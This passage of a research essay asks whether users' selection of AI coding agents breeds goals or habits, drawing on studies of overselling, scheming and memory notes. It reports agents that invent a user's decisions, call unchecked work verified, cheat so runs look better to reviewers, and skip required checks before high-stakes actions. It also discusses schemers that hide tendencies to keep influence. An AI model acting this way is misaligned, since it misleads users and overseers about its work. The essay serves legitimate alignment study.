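In the example, B's unfinished work might look finished because B habitually ends every run with a confident summary, has a goal of pleasing the user, or is poor at noticing its own mistakes. Users would keep B's runs at the same rate in each case, provided the percentages were the same.

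### What users miss

Several studies suggest that users often keep work with faults they haven't noticed, though none of them measures an agent's goals.

Baumann and colleagues scanned the commits in SWE-chat with Semgrep, a program that looks for known kinds of security weakness, and counted the warnings that each commit introduced. Vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote nearly all the code, introduced 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when humans and agents both contributed and 0.12 when humans wrote everything. Developers had already committed this code, so they had either missed or accepted any real faults among these warnings.

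The fourfold difference may overstate how much riskier the agents' code is. The rate for all commits was 0.13, so vibe coding must have contributed only a few percent of the added lines, even though it made up 41 percent of sessions. The human-only commits must therefore have been very large on average. If many of them included copied or generated files with little for Semgrep to flag, the human rate would be lower than it is for ordinary code. The tasks may also have differed.

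Agents also sometimes give users a false impression of their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to look for overselling. It defines overselling as leading a reasonable user to think that the work is better, more complete or better verified than the evidence supports. The study found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions it examined.

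In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its broken question tool returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions and committed them to a file for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a link in a web page's sidebar as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page without logging in.

The 1.8 percent figure leaves out milder overselling. It also doesn't measure what users miss, because it includes cases they noticed. In the first case, the user immediately asked where the answers had come from. The figure also includes cases where the agent later corrected itself. The definition didn't require intent, so an agent could oversell through carelessness, habit or pursuit of a goal.

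Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied whether users react to failures. They used a language model to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it flagged some kind of failure in 63 percent. In 79 percent of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12 percent were visible, and 9 percent were mixed. Common invisible failures included confident wrong answers that the user accepted and plausible answers to a question the user hadn't meant to ask.

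However, a silent user may have noticed the failure. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops. Someone who recognises a bad answer and leaves has rejected it, so the 79 percent isn't an estimate of how often users accept bad work. The invisible share was 50 percent in conversations with more than one user message.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from about 42 percent to under 10 percent, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. But the method partly explains why so many were invisible, because these were single exchanges with no real user to react to the new answers. Among the most common subjects in the original conversations, software development was most strongly associated with visible failure, probably because programmers can test what they get.

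Code that passes its tests can also have problems that a careful reviewer would find. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an agent that passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of programming tasks. Reviewers read a subset of its changes and found none ready to merge. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model now, so the result is weak evidence of the size of the gap today.

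Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents much like disposition B. Its author found in early 2026 that agents on hard tasks often oversold their work and stopped before finishing, and that runs that cheated could accomplish less but look better, even to AI reviewers. These are one researcher's impressions of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, mostly on unusually difficult tasks that were hard to check. The researcher thought there was a 70 percent chance the problem would be much smaller within a year.

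### The argument that selection favours motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) expect selection on behaviour to favour particular motives as well as useful habits. They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the AI that affect its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training, or some other process, to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will be influential, we can diagram what causes a pattern to be strengthened and ask which patterns would bring about those causes.

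For an AI trained on passing tests and on a rating from another model, Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motivation that could all earn the maximum reward:

- Fitness-seekers aim directly at being selected, or at something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that being selected would help them get, such as long-term power.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as passing whatever tests are present and saying what the rating model likes.

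The motivation the developers intended is usually missing from this list. If breaking an instruction sometimes earns more reward than following it, an AI that always follows instructions will score below the maximum. Disposition A also scores below the maximum when fewer than 43 percent of checks are close.

General motives could have an advantage over narrow drives in unfamiliar situations. A kludge has no suitable drive for a new kind of task, while a fitness-seeker can work out what the new task rewards. In the earlier example, suppose disposition C resembles B but can also recognise users who check closely, and finishes 70 percent of their tasks. Its keep rate is

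k(C) = 0.70c + 0.85(1 − c)

which is higher than A's unless every check is close. With 20 percent close checks, users keep 82 percent of C's runs, compared with 78 percent of B's. Closer checking would then never give A the advantage, because even if every check were close, users would keep 70 percent of the runs of both.

This calculation doesn't show that C has a goal. An agent could get the same keep rate from a habit of working carefully whenever a request mentions tests, if the users who mention tests also check closely. A general motive has an advantage over such a habit only when the signs of a careful user keep changing and the agent has to recognise new ones.

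Selection can favor several motivations equally, so Mallen and Shlegeris also consider which ones training is likely to produce. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than many separate drives. There are also many possible long-term goals, and nearly all of them would give an AI a reason to scheme. But habits are quicker to apply than reasoning about how to be selected. A commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn. Nobody knows how much weight each of these considerations deserves.

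Most of this argument concerns training by developers. It applies fairly directly to users when a provider turns their ratings into rewards. The part closest to configurations is a short discussion of shared memory, in which texts that influence the AI compete to persist. Some people worry that this would favour schemers, because an AI with long-term aims has the most reason to shape its future motives. Mallen and Shlegeris call the current discussion of such processes quite speculative.

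Choosing among whole models could also favour scheming, according to Redwood Research. Companies prefer training methods whose models behave well in use. If training rewards cheating, this preference favours models that cheat in training and stop afterwards. Schemers would do this, but other models might too. Users may add to the pressure by abandoning models they catch cheating, which leaves in use the models that cheat without getting caught.

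### The argument for habits

The opposing view is that user selection is too weak and inconsistent, and its effects too poorly inherited, to give agents a coherent goal. On this view, it produces habits, such as writing confident summaries or, in chat assistants, flattering users.

The example with A and B can show how much poor inheritance matters. Suppose a copy of a configuration keeps the original's disposition with probability h. Otherwise the disposition is lost, and the copy goes back to the model's usual mixture, in which 10 percent have disposition B. With 20 percent close checks, B's share settles at these levels:

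| Chance that a copy keeps the disposition | B's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 100% | Approaches 100% |

An advantage of 11 percent per round therefore has very little effect unless at least nine in ten copies keep the disposition. A weaker advantage would require even more reliable copying. Most goals probably have an average advantage well below 11 percent, because users' opposing preferences partly cancel out.

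Later experience can also undo what selection has produced. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, an agent learns how often its environment rewards finishing the task and how often it rewards good conduct. If the environment changes, an agent with more past experience takes proportionally longer to adapt, but a limited memory shortens that time. For example, an agent that counts all its past rewards, and has 1,000 for good conduct, needs about 1,000 for finishing the task before it is equally inclined to do either. One that remembers only its last 100 rewards needs 50. An agent that has a small memory and moves between users may not keep any one goal for long.

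Even the essays that raise concerns about motives partly support this view. Mallen and Shlegeris note that current models still behave much as their initial training on text would suggest, and that they probably miss many rewarding tricks because they never try them. Redwood Research attributes most of the overselling it describes to a kludge of drives that did well in training rather than to a coherent misaligned goal, though it still regards the problem as serious.

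A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model omits the AI's own reflection, which may be the main influence on its motives. It also predicts that cultural processes will matter a great deal once AIs are stable enough for them, but says current AIs tend to become unstable in very long contexts, where their errors accumulate.

Language models can already act on a goal stated in a sentence, so selection only has to preserve that sentence. The weakest part of the case for habits is its assumption that selection would have to build a goal from small pieces. Liang and colleagues had users tell an agent to "prioritize speed here" during a minor coding task. A judge found a standing goal of speed in 77 to 99 percent of the notes that agents wrote afterwards, depending on the model. Only 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to that task.

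These notes also affected what agents did later. With the notes about speed, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the necessary check before high-stakes actions in 51 to 57 percent of runs where it should have asked the user first, and in 72 percent of coding runs where it could have done the check itself. Without memory, it almost never skipped the check. A single session was enough to create and pass on something that functions much like a goal, without any selection. If users then kept such notes because the work came back sooner, selection could spread that goal.

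In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave five models notes from sessions in which users had asked for kindness after a painful event. With these notes, all five were 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer a user's poem to a better one. Notes from users who had suffered from uncritical feedback had the opposite effect: four of the five models found flaws in nearly half or more of the sound arguments they reviewed. Notes can therefore carry dispositions reliably enough, but different users' notes push models in opposite directions, so many local goals are more likely than one goal common to all users.

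User selection alone seems more likely to favour habits of presentation than a new long-term goal, because such habits make almost every run more appealing to users, while a long-term goal may hardly affect what they see. A simple goal already written into a note or instruction file is an exception, because copying can preserve it almost perfectly. There is no evidence that user selection has ever produced scheming, only arguments about what selection could favour.

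### How to tell a selected goal from a selected habit

A habit is a disposition to take a particular kind of action in certain circumstances, while a goal is a disposition to bring about a result by whatever means are available. The two differ in degree. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that we can describe any behaviour as goal-seeking if we define the goal as taking that action. The more useful description is the one that better predicts what the agent will do in a situation it hasn't met before.

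Suppose an agent regularly declares success on unfinished work. We could put it in situations where a habit of declaring success and a goal of winning approval should lead to different behaviour.

| New situation | With a habit of declaring success | With a goal of winning approval |
|---|---|---|
| An expert will check every part of the work | Declares success as usual | Does more of the work, or admits the gaps |
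| The user promises top ratings for reports of failure | Declares success as usual | Reports failures, perhaps including invented ones |
| The user will see only a screenshot, with no summary | Puts no special effort into the screenshot | Makes the screenshot look good |
| The usual wording now annoys the user | Keeps using it | Finds other wording |

Any single result could have another explanation. An honest agent would also admit gaps to an expert, so we need to compare how it behaves when nobody will check. A capable agent might also be mistaken about what the user wants. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that gets less reward because it refuses to write the expected answers straight into its code. Training might teach it to want the reward, or to believe that developers approve of this shortcut. If clearly telling it that they don't approve stops the behaviour, a mistaken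 belief is the more likely explanation.

Existing observations are mixed. In Redwood Research's essay, agents typically admitted at once, when asked, that they hadn't completed all their instructions. This fits a habit better than a determined effort to appear successful. But when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agents often made excuses, and they were much more responsive when a human hinted at the same problem. This difference is closer to what we would expect from agents with a goal of approval, although training could also have produced separate habits for the two situations.

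The notes about speed allow a similar test. An agent following a rule against checking should skip checks even when they would save time. If its goal is speed, it should ask the user a quick question when this avoids an hour of work, and find shortcuts that did not come up in the original session. Liang and colleagues measured only whether agents skipped necessary checks, so their results fit both descriptions.

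Schemers are harder to identify. Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call honest tests, in which they credibly offer an AI high reward for harmful behaviour. An AI that cares only about reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency. A schemer, which wants lasting influence, should refuse so that it protects its reputation. An AI with good values should also refuse, because the behaviour is harmful. Refusal therefore counts against simple reward-seeking but can't distinguish a schemer from a trustworthy agent.

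Even clear evidence of a goal wouldn't show that user selection had favoured it, because training or a single instruction could have put it there. A direct experiment would start with many varied configurations and divide them at random into two groups. Users would choose which configurations to keep and copy in one group, and researchers would pick the same number at random in the other. After ten or more rounds, researchers would test both groups in new situations like those in the table. If a goal was consistently more common in the user-selected group across several repetitions of the experiment, user selection would be the best explanation. Removing the goal from some configurations while leaving the rest of the text unchanged would then show whether users had selected for the goal itself or whether it had spread alongside something else they selected for. Nobody seems to have published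 such an experiment.

The final tests would have to stay out of the selection process. *From personas to intentions*, an essay on studying AI motives, warns that training can improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motives. User selection could have the same effect. If users begin to keep agents because those agents admit failure to experts, this behavior becomes another visible result, and researchers will need a new situation to find out what else the agents would do.
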